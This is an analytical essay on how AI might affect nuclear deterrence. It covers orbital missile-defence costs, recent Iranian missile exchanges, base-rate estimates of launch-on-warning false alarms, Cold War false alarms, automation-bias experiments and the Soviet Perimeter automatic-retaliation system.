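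An orbital interceptor would attack a missile during its boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, when its engines are burning. This greatly helps the defender, because a hit destroys every warhead on the missile and the missile hasn't yet released its decoys. But the interceptor has to be close by, and satellites in low orbit keep moving. According to extracts from CBO's report in The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*, firing two shots at each of ten ICBMs requires 20 interceptors within reach. To keep 20 within reach at all times, the United States would need 7,800 in orbit, or 390 for each one within reach.

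Air resistance at that height would bring each satellite down after about five years, so the country would need roughly 30,000 of them over 20 years. CBO puts the cost of this layer at $743 billion. It doesn't expect cheaper rockets to reduce that figure much, because launches would account for less than 5 per cent of it. Defense One (2026) reports that CBO's total would fall to $448 billion without the orbital interceptors. Guetlein has told lawmakers that the orbital boost-phase interceptors won't go into production if the Pentagon can't make them affordable.

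Faster decisions could reduce the number of satellites the defence needs. Suppose a missile's engines burn for three minutes and the defence takes one minute to detect it and fire, leaving the interceptor two minutes to reach the missile. If software saved 30 seconds, each satellite could cover an area about 56 per cent larger, and the defence would need about a third fewer satellites. Even firing instantly would reduce the number by only a little over half. No president could approve each shot in the time available, so the government would have to authorise the software in advance.

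The closest precedent is Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the late 1980s for thousands of small interceptors in orbit. Each would have had its own sensors and computer, so that it could attack a missile without detailed instructions from the ground. Autonomy did not remove the need to build and replace so many interceptors, and Pimpale says the plan was abandoned because of its cost. The Soviet Union had also collapsed by the time the Clinton administration cancelled the plan in 1993.

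The present programme is at an early stage. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the first milestone in a prize competition for orbital interceptors, and the Space Force plans to begin flight tests in 2027. In November, CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*, which covered the same milestone, reported that defence officials had dropped SpaceX and two other firms from work on satellite-control software, and two more from work on firing interceptors, because they had not performed well enough. SpaceX remained in the running for the hardware.

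Funding is also uncertain. Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, and Trump wanted another $18 billion for 2027. In August, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reported Guetlein's appeal for the money. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated in September that Congress was unlikely to provide it.

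CBO's system would include software to coordinate its four layers of interceptors, but each layer could operate on its own if it lost contact with national command. The layers would then be more likely to waste interceptors on the same warheads, as in the random assignment example. CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with their current nuclear forces. It did not estimate how the system would perform in the case that matters most for deterrence, after an American first strike had destroyed most of those forces.

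### The missile exchanges of 2024 to 2026

Iran's attacks on Israel and on American bases are the best recent evidence of how modern defences perform against large missile attacks. In the April 2024 attack, which Aschenbrenner cites for its 99 per cent interception rate, about half of Iran's weapons were slow drones. In October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles and no drones, and satellite images later showed around 30 impacts at a single air base. The mix of weapons affects the interception rate. In June 2025 Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles over 12 days, and Israel put its success rate at about 86 per cent.

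A much larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. *More Than 90% of Iranian Missiles Intercepted*, published during the fighting by JINSA, a Washington institute that favours close US–Israeli defence ties, put the interception rate for missiles and drones together above 90 per cent. Iran had fired about 380 ballistic missiles at Israel by one point in March, according to Globes' *Are there sufficient interceptors for the Iran war?*. At a 90 per cent interception rate, 38 of them would get through.

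The defenders used up interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. Patriot batteries defending the Gulf states fired 943 in the first four days, equal to about 18 months of production. The United States defended Israel by firing more than 200 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles near the end of their flight. Business Today's *US fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors to defend Israel*, citing the Washington Post, puts that at nearly half the American stock. American ships fired over 100 interceptors of other types, while Israel fired fewer than 100 Arrow and about 90 David's Sling interceptors.

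By August the reported losses were higher. Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) cited a CNN report that the war had used up nearly 80 per cent of American THAAD interceptors and half the Patriots. The Post's figure covered only the defence of Israel, which may explain some of the difference. Globes cites a congressional study that put the price of a THAAD interceptor at $12.7 million and the time needed to rebuild the stock at three to eight years. In September, Watkins' *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (2026) still reported a risk of critical shortages.

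As the war went on, Iran moved from large barrages, which can saturate a defence, to smaller and more frequent ones, which can exhaust it. Cheap drones are well suited to the second tactic because the defender may spend an expensive interceptor on each. Neither tactic requires autonomous coordination.

These wars are an imperfect guide to a nuclear exchange, mainly because an interception rate of 90 per cent would have far worse consequences against nuclear warheads. Israel could absorb 38 conventional warheads and continue fighting, but the same number of nuclear warheads could destroy most of its cities.

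The weapons and the timing also differ. ICBM warheads arrive faster than Iran's missiles and can travel with decoys, which follow the same path through space even though they are lighter. Patriot and THAAD batteries protect limited areas, so the United States would need a great many to cover its whole territory. Iran's attacks lasted for weeks, which gave the defenders time to adjust, but a nuclear power could fire everything it had within minutes. Production rates would therefore hardly matter once a nuclear attack began, although a long conventional war beforehand could leave the defender with few interceptors.

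The wars provide some evidence of a link between how many launchers survive attack and how many missiles get through the defences. Israeli researchers cited by Globes estimated in March that attacks had destroyed about 200 Iranian launchers and trapped another 135, leaving about 120 in use. Those losses probably helped the defences by reducing the number of missiles Iran could fire at once. But the United States and Israel destroyed the launchers over many days, and a nuclear-armed Iran could have used them before losing them.

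### Could AI reverse the cost-exchange ratio?

The cost-exchange ratio is how much the defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends. Pimpale gets a ratio of ten to one against the defender by assuming a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. He then supposes that AI lowers the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile stays at $1 million. The ratio would then be one to ten, and building more interceptors would be a sensible investment.

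That illustration assumes a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's price, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall. An interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as a missile, so A would break even only if every interceptor hit.

The cost ratio is worse for the defender when it must fire several interceptors at each warhead. Suppose A wants to hold average arrivals to two. If its interceptors hit half the time, it needs 103 against 27 warheads and 432 against 80. Each warhead that B adds therefore forces A to buy about six more interceptors. If an interceptor and a single-warhead missile each cost $1 million, A must spend about $6 million to offset each missile B adds. Interceptors that hit 80 per cent of the time would reduce that to about $3 million. With Pimpale's $100,000 interceptors, A would spend only about $620,000 per $1 million missile, even if they hit only half the time.

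The cost gap is wider for interceptors in orbit. CBO's $743 billion layer can engage ten ICBMs launched together, so each additional missile would require roughly $74 billion of satellites over 20 years. If B could add an ICBM for $200 million, an invented figure, A would have to spend about 370 times as much to counter it. If A's costs fell tenfold, A would still have to spend 37 times as much.

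Pimpale's argument from total cost is stronger. After a first strike, A may need to stop only a few missiles, and a country with a large economy can accept a bad cost ratio if the total is small enough. At a tenth of CBO's estimate, a layer able to engage ten missiles would cost about $74 billion over 20 years, well within Golden Dome's planned budget. At CBO's ratio of satellites to targets, 100,000 interceptors could engage about 128 missiles launched together. At a tenth of CBO's price, they would cost about $220 billion, plus $44 billion a year for replacements. The United States could afford this, though it would be a huge programme.

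A's defence would still depend on B failing to respond. Pimpale accepts that B could keep up for a while by building more missiles, but expects A to win in the end because its costs are lower. For that to happen, A would need a larger cost advantage than he forecasts. B could also use decoys against interceptors that attack later in flight, or build missiles whose engines burn for less time. In the earlier example, shortening the burn from three minutes to two and a half would force A to build about 78 per cent more satellites.

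The argument also assumes that AI lowers only A's costs. If B's costs fell by the same proportion, the ratio would not change. If A's fell tenfold and B's fivefold, the ratio would shift in A's favour by only a factor of two.

### What happens when both sides build more

If AI made weapons cheaper for everyone, both sides could build more of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that doubling both forces can favour one side, even though the ratio between them stays the same.

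Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth to help the attacker at first and the defender later in several kinds of conflict. Their simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is of little use because the attacker can go round it, but doubling its length closes the gap. Similarly, an attacker can concentrate on gaps in a small army's line, while a large enough army can defend every point. They call the stage at which the defender has covered everything "defensive saturation", which is almost the opposite of saturating a missile defence, where the attacker fires more missiles than the defence can intercept.

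They don't expect missile defence to follow this pattern. In the model they use, the average number of missiles that hit the target is:

$$E = q \, a \, (1-p)^{d/a}$$

Here *a* is the number of attacking missiles, *d* is the number of interceptors, *p* is the chance that an interceptor hits, and *q* is the chance that an unintercepted missile hits its target. If *q* is 1 and *p* is 0.5, then 100 missiles against 100 interceptors produce 50 hits. With 1,000 on each side, half the missiles still get through, but they produce 500 hits, so the attacker gains when both sides grow by the same factor.

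To escape this result, a defender would need a wall of interceptors so dense that nothing could pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because the interceptors would get in one another's way and might destroy each other. They think it is more plausible for drones, which can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several targets in turn. Their missile example is a warship under attack, and the model covers only one round of firing. A defence that could fire, check the results and fire again would do better than the formula predicts, but it would still need enough interceptors and time.

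In a nuclear exchange, the missiles facing the defence may belong to the victim of the first strike. If the same fraction of a larger arsenal survived, growth on both sides would help the victim retaliate. With 80 surviving warheads against 100 interceptors, 35 get through; with 800 against 1,000, 350 do. The damage a leader would accept is unlikely to grow with the arsenals, so cheaper weapons for both sides would usually strengthen deterrence against a first strike, but they would also make any war much worse.

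Attacks on command networks may scale differently. Garfinkel and Dafoe also model two sides searching for flaws in the defender's software, where the attacker can exploit only those the defender has missed. Suppose the software has ten flaws. If each side independently finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. Better AI tools for both sides could therefore make B's launch orders less secure at first and more secure later, as long as B repaired the flaws it found and did not keep adding new ones.

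## Estimating the risk of launching on a false alarm

Country B can save its silo missiles from Country A's attack by firing them before the first warhead lands. In the ordinary attack on B's 300 warheads, A destroyed 90 of the 100 in silos and left B with 80 altogether. If B had launched every silo missile on warning, it could have retaliated with 170. In the AI-assisted attack that also found all the submarines, launching on warning would have raised the number from 7 to 105. The option is therefore most valuable to a state whose other forces are easy to find, and better search technology makes it more tempting. However, B might launch on a false alarm.

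### The minutes between detection and impact

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, told the US Senate that satellites would be the first American sensors to detect a Soviet attack. Radars would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes and ICBMs several minutes later. The submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the radars and command posts before the ICBMs landed, so the whole system might be available for only a short part of the ICBMs' half-hour flight.

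According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the radars of the early 1960s could give about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites that followed could give 25 to 30. Yet in 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Other steps use up most of the flight time, as this invented timetable for B illustrates.

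| Step | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Officers assess the alarm | 3 | 1 |
| Officers reach the leader and advisers | 4 | 4 |
| Officers describe the attack and the options | 3 | 1 |
| Officers verify and send the order | 3 | 3 |
| Crews launch | 2 | 2 |
| The last missiles get clear of their silos | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the decision, out of 30 | 9 | 13 |

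In this example AI saves four minutes by combining sensor data faster and preparing the briefing. It can't shorten the time needed to reach the leader or to get the missiles out of their silos. If A's missiles came from a submarine and arrived in 15 minutes, B couldn't complete the other steps in time, because they would take 17 minutes even with AI. A government determined to launch before such an attack landed would have to drop some steps, and the easiest to drop are those in which people check and consult.

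The leader could use the four minutes to deliberate or to launch sooner. Suppose B's radars can first detect the attack at minute 10. Without AI, the briefing ends at minute 11, so the leader always has the radar evidence before deciding. With AI, it ends at minute 7, when the satellites are still the only source of evidence. AI can't make the radar evidence arrive sooner, because the missiles must first climb into the radars' view. A leader who decided immediately after the briefing would therefore have weaker evidence than without AI, while one who waited until minute 20, the last safe moment, would have 13 minutes to deliberate, ten of them with the radar report.

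*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a long-running disagreement between scholars who expect better warning to give leaders more time and scholars who expect automation to make escalation too fast for people to control. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), Messmer sees a chance to use the extra time to de-escalate. Shanahan thinks the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions, or of reducing human involvement in them, probably outweigh the benefits. The timetable suggests that the outcome depends on whether the leader must wait for data from a second kind of sensor, which governments can decide in advance. General Cotton's promise that AI would "accelerate" decision-making is compatible with either choice.

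Governments have changed such rules before. The National Security Archive reports the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's view that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when planners adopted an option to launch while under attack. Earlier safeguards had included confirmation that a Soviet nuclear attack was in progress or had occurred.

### How often an alarm would be real

Suppose that in any year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that A attacks B and a 1 in 100 chance that B's warning system produces a false alarm that passes every machine check, and that the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. In 100,000 such years, B would detect 99 of 100 attacks and have 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, or 9 per cent, would be real.

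If B launched automatically on every alarm, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 30 years would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent.

Now suppose a person reviews each alarm and rejects 95 per cent of the false ones and 5 per cent of the real ones. The yearly chance of a mistaken launch falls to 1 in 2,000, and the chance over 30 years to about 1.5 per cent. About 35 per cent of the alarms that pass review would still be false, and each would lead to a mistaken launch.

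The drawback of the review is that B would sometimes reject a real alarm and lose its silo missiles. But the chance of an attack in 30 years is only 3 per cent, and the chance that the reviewer would reject the alarm is 5 per cent, so the chance of both is about 0.15 per cent. B would accept that risk in exchange for cutting the risk of a mistaken launch by more than 24 percentage points. B would still have 80 warheads after the ordinary attack, so rejecting a real alarm would weaken its retaliation but not prevent it.

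This result depends on false alarms being much more common than attacks. If false alarms occurred once in 10,000 years, 91 per cent of alarms would be real and automatic launch would carry a 0.3 per cent risk of a mistaken launch over 30 years. Anyone who wants to automate launch on warning has to show that false alarms are that rare, even if the system has a high detection rate.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

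American warning crews often dismiss odd signals. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences between command posts in 1979 and the first half of 1980, most about harmless events that sensors had picked up. Officers held another 147 conferences about detections that might threaten North America. Only four events in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. Officers had never called a missile attack conference, which would have included the president.

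The table describes four alarms that got further than most.

| Date | What the machines reported | Cause | Why people doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass Soviet attack | Simulated attack data in the live computers | Other warning systems reported no launches |
| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A faulty chip in communications equipment | The sensors showed nothing, the numbers made no sense, and different command posts saw different attacks |
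| 6 June 1980 | Soviet ICBMs | The same fault, while engineers were trying to reproduce it | The sensors showed nothing |
| September 1983 | Five American ICBMs heading for the Soviet Union | Sunlight that the warning system mistook for missiles | Five missiles seemed too few for an attack, and the system was new |

The data behind the November 1979 alarm came from software that simulated a Soviet attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Brzezinski told him of receiving reports first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. By this second-hand account, Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned that the other warning systems had detected nothing.

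On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. The command ordered bomber crews to start their engines, although NORAD, the supposed source of the warning, said it had detected no missiles. To test its communication lines, NORAD continuously sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending.

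Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received the Soviet alarm and decided on his own judgement not to report an attack. A more obedient officer would have passed the warning on, and according to Messmer, Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for breaking procedure.

In these cases, people relied on the pattern of the supposed attack and on independent sensors. The pattern gave Petrov his main reason for doubt, but a real attacker might also begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. The pattern would have been little help in November 1979, because the simulation was meant to look like a real attack. Independent sensors showed that the November alarm and both June alarms were false. An automatic launcher connected to NORAD's messages might have fired in June 1980, while one connected directly to the sensors would not have.

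Officials and auditors disagreed about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people had assessed the data correctly. In 1985 GAO, Congress's auditing agency, testified that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be right, since starting bomber engines is a reaction to a warning but still several decisions away from an attack.

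Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, expected more false alarms and relied on "human safeguards" to contain them. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that the same alarms could have had worse results during a serious crisis or a Soviet missile test. An alarm could well have coincided with a test. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) records that on 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the first June alarm, a Soviet submarine exercise included four real launches, one of which appeared to be heading for the United States.

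Some alarms also left very little time for checking. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook an object falling from orbit for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes what appears to be the same alarm. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, told Brzezinski that the alarm had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

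Counting the Oregon alarm, people correctly rejected all five serious false alarms. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the 95 per cent rejection rate in the example. A review that caught only 55 per cent of false alarms would have a 5 per cent chance of catching five in a row. With a 55 per cent rejection rate, B's risk of a mistaken launch over 30 years would be about 13 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent. It would take 59 correct rejections in a row to show with reasonable confidence that people catch 95 per cent of false alarms. The 147 lesser conferences add some evidence, but most of those alarms were probably easier to dismiss.

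Failure to recognise a real attack is harder to study, because the crews have never faced one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June data were false. They asked whether the same crews could have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of bad data.

NORAD fixed the known faults without AI. It built a separate test centre for $16 million, stopped testing its lines with messages formatted like real warnings, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer was told to compare NORAD's warning with the sensors' own data before alerting the bombers. GAO expected these changes to prevent a repeat, but warned that no system could cover every exception.

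### VRYAN and biased input

Leaders judge an alarm partly by how likely they already think an attack is. An intelligence service can distort that judgement, as the Soviet VRYAN programme (a Russian abbreviation for "surprise nuclear missile attack") shows. According to a speech by the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, the agency's "main objective" from 1981 was "not to miss" an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). KGB officers abroad looked for signs of such preparations, and a computer model in Moscow compared Soviet and American strength.

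An order not to miss anything encourages people to report too much. An officer who left out a sign of war risked a catastrophe and a ruined career, while one who reported a harmless event risked little. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent Moscow alarming reports they didn't believe themselves. More reports, or a better program for combining them, wouldn't have corrected this bias. A model that treated the reports as independent evidence would have given a higher probability of war as they accumulated.

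In B's case, the chance of a real attack in any one week is about 1 in 52,000, and the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 5,200. Suppose that biased reports convince B's leader that the chance of an attack this week is 1 in 1,000. If an alarm sounds, the leader will think it is 84 per cent likely to be real, when the true figure is still 9 per cent. The leader would have reasoned correctly from a wrong starting estimate. A human reviewer who had read the same reports would probably share the error and reject fewer false alarms.

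By the autumn of 1983, some senior Soviet officials feared that NATO would use a military exercise as cover for a first strike. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* reports that on 9 November, American photographs showed armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany. Officials who fear such an attack may also consider striking first, without waiting for an alarm.

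### The case for AI in early warning

As in the search for submarines, a more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. Optimists think AI could reduce both kinds of error by distinguishing missiles from other objects more accurately.

Agahi, in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), gives several examples of how software could help check missile warnings. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to eliminate false missile tracks. AI could also compare the infrared signal of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections that human analysts might miss.

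Some of these tools might have helped in the past. A program that checked whether each warning matched the sensor data could have flagged the June 1980 messages at once, though ordinary software could have done the same. Better image recognition might have identified the sunlight in 1983 if its training data had included similar reflections. Image recognition would not have settled the purpose of the Soviet missiles launched in March 1980, because those launches were real. Agahi notes that recognising a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which depends on politics and military context.

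Suppose AI cuts B's false alarms tenfold, to 1 in 1,000 a year, and raises detection to 99.9 per cent. Half of all alarms would then be real. Automatic launch would still carry a 3 per cent risk of launching on a false alarm over 30 years, twice the risk with the old machines and a human check. AI would have to cut false alarms twentyfold to match the human check it replaced. If B kept a human check that was still 95 per cent effective, the risk would fall to 0.15 per cent, so AI is most useful alongside a human check.

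### Scarce data and deliberate deception

Whether AI has enough data to learn from depends on its task. The American warning centre received data on up to 600 real missile launches a year in the late Cold War, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*. Engineers can use such records to train a program to recognise a rocket, but they have no records of a large nuclear attack. Messmer adds that there is little data from nuclear crises, and that a program trained on other crises might miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. Simulations can provide more data, but only based on what their designers think an attack would look like.

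It is also hard to prove that false alarms have become rare. To be 95 per cent confident that they occur less than once in 1,000 years, B would need about 3,000 years of operation without one. If the new software raised no false alarms when run on 40 years of old sensor data, that would show only that they probably occur less than once in 13 years. Engineers could also test the software on many invented situations, but they might not think of the one that eventually causes a false alarm, such as the particular angle of sunlight that caused one in 1983.

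Deception makes past performance an even weaker guide. In the base-rate example, false alarms are accidents that are equally likely in any week, but someone who wanted to cause one could choose the middle of a crisis, when leaders already expected an attack. Shanahan warns that adversaries could use fabricated recordings and tailored disinformation to manipulate warning indicators, and that one model's errors could spread to others. A third country or a terrorist group might want to cause a false alarm, whereas a country planning a first strike would more likely want to hide its launch, which would increase missed alarms. Two kinds of sensor protect well against deception only if different programs interpret their data, because otherwise one trick could defeat both.

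### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. If warning officers had it, they would catch fewer of the machine's mistakes. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, would make them reject more real alarms.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures, with parts of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice that supposedly came from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained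 or still undergoing testing and training. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer on AI advice was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a little more, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who got every practice picture right changed their answers less often than people who got none right.

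Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, they estimated that cadets followed it in 8 per cent and the public in 18 per cent.

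If B's reviewers accepted false alarms at those rates, the risk of a mistaken launch over 30 years would be about 2.5 per cent at the cadets' rate and 5 per cent at the public's, compared with 26 per cent for automatic launch. But the experiment is only a rough guide to missile warning. Participants in the easier rounds could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer, whereas a warning officer sees only sensor data. No lives depended on the participants' answers. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the difference between the two groups may not be due to military training. The test also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice an attack because the machine has raised no alarm.

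In war, missile crews have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the crews' organisation habitually relied on the automated settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

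More reliable machines may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. If AI made B's false alarms ten times rarer, officers might never see one in their careers. If, as a result, they rejected only 50 per cent of false alarms instead of 95 per cent, the risk of a mistaken launch over 30 years would be 1.5 per cent, the same as before the improvement.

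## Judging whether automatic retaliation would deter

A state can secure retaliation by launching on warning, before the attack lands. It can also wait and arrange for its surviving weapons to fire even if its leaders are dead. Automatic retaliation does this with a system that orders or launches a second strike without a new decision by the national leadership. The best-known example is the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand.

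### How Perimeter worked

Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND Corporation study, outlines how Perimeter works, though accounts differ in detail. Leaders normally leave the system off and switch it on in a crisis. Its sensors then monitor for signs of a nuclear explosion: light, radioactivity, seismic shocks and a sudden rise in air pressure. If they detect an explosion, for example near a command post outside Moscow, and the links to the national leadership also fail, the system treats the combination as evidence of a nuclear attack.

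Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, said the system would also check whether the links still worked. If they did, and 15 minutes to an hour passed with no more signs of attack, Perimeter would shut down, on the assumption that someone was alive to order a counterattack. If the links were dead, launch authority would pass to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. They could fire command missiles, which fly over the country and broadcast launch orders by radio to the nuclear forces.

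On this account, people kept the final decision, but it moved from the leaders to a few officers. Barrett points out that these officers would know almost nothing beyond the machine's report of an explosion and a broken link.

In the early 1990s, former Soviet officials contradicted one another about the trigger. Colonel General Varfolomey Korobushin described a system that, once activated, would launch every missile automatically. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviet Union had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said engineers had designed one but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had turned it down on Korobushin's advice. Western analysts also disagree about how much of the system the Soviet Union deployed. The command missiles are better documented than the trigger, since the Soviet Union flight-tested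 them from 1979.

Russian statements since then haven't settled the matter. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, from a blog on Russian defence policy, translates a November 2018 interview with General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces. Yesin said that Perimeter "is functioning, and it is even improved", but he did not describe any sensors or explain how the system starts. The blog also summarises an article by a retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, who wrote that Perimeter made its decisions independently and that Russia took it off duty in June 1995. But the commander of the missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said in 2011 that it was operational. In 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Dead Hand in a public quarrel with Donald Trump, who then announced that he had repositioned two nuclear submarines.

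Asked whether Perimeter could guarantee retaliation, Yesin acknowledged its main limit, which is that Russia could launch only the missiles that survived the first strike. In the retaliation formula, Perimeter raises *C*, the chance that the order goes out and arrives, but not *S*, the number of surviving warheads. Suppose that an attack on Country B's leaders would cut *C* to 50 per cent and that a system like Perimeter would restore it to 90 per cent. After the ordinary attack, which leaves 80 warheads, the average number that receive an order rises from 40 to 72. After the AI-assisted attack in which no submarine escapes, it rises from about four to about six.

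The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and a system unknown to the Americans could not deter them. Barrett suggests that its most important effect was on Soviet generals in Moscow. If they were confident of retaliating after an attack, they would feel less need to strike first or to launch on warning.

### The case for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so a first strike might cripple American command before anyone could order retaliation. An automated system would make retaliation more certain and a first strike less attractive.

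One reply is that machines lack the contextual judgement a person can bring to a strange signal. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites Stanislav Petrov, who doubted the 1983 alarm partly because Soviet radars had not picked up any missiles. Another worry is that automated systems can do harm quickly, and nobody could reverse a nuclear launch. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, though the market recovered.

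A rival might also hack the system, either to start a war or to prevent retaliation. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran war games with officers, officials and academics in which some groups had a way into the opponent's nuclear command network. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, many of those groups used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had it launched a nuclear attack. A retaliation system with a known flaw could therefore encourage the attack it was meant to prevent. Disconnecting the system from the internet might not be enough, since Stuxnet reached an Iranian nuclear facility that was not connected to it.

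Even researchers who favour more AI in nuclear command mostly reject automatic retaliation. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams think AI could strengthen stability in other ways, but want a human to remain in control of targeting and launch.

These replies count more strongly against a system that fires on warning than against one that waits for explosions. Petrov's alarm involved no explosion, so it could not have set off the kind of trigger Barrett describes. Lowther and McGiffin's concern about time doesn't establish a need for AI. Faster weapons might kill a president before the warning conference had finished, but a system designed to act after the president's death doesn't need to fire before the missiles land. American submarines could also wait for hours, provided someone could eventually send them an order.

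### Making a threat believable by giving up control

An attacker might gamble that a leader whose country was already devastated would see no point in retaliating. Handing the decision to a machine in advance removes the leader's chance to reconsider after an attack, which may make the threat easier to believe.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained this logic with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can prevent a crash. Schelling also described a weaker commitment, the "threat that leaves something to chance". If two climbers are roped together, neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge and make an accident more likely. An automated launcher could work in either way, by making retaliation certain or by making a crisis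 more dangerous for both sides.

Making retaliation more certain only matters if the rival doubted it would happen. Suppose Country A's leader values a successful attack at 10 points and counts retaliation as a loss of 100. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 10 per cent. If A already thinks that B's leader would retaliate half the time, a machine that raises the chance to 90 per cent does not change A's decision. If A valued success at 70 points, the machine would deter an attack that A would otherwise consider worthwhile.

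Most scholars already find a state's threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on its homeland credible. They disagree about threats made for other purposes, such as protecting an ally or keeping captured territory. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons help a state get its way except in self-defence, which they attribute to other states not believing the threats. Automation could therefore add more credibility to an aggressor's threat than to a victim's. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call Perimeter fundamentally defensive but warn that Russia could use automation to deter NATO from defending an invaded country.

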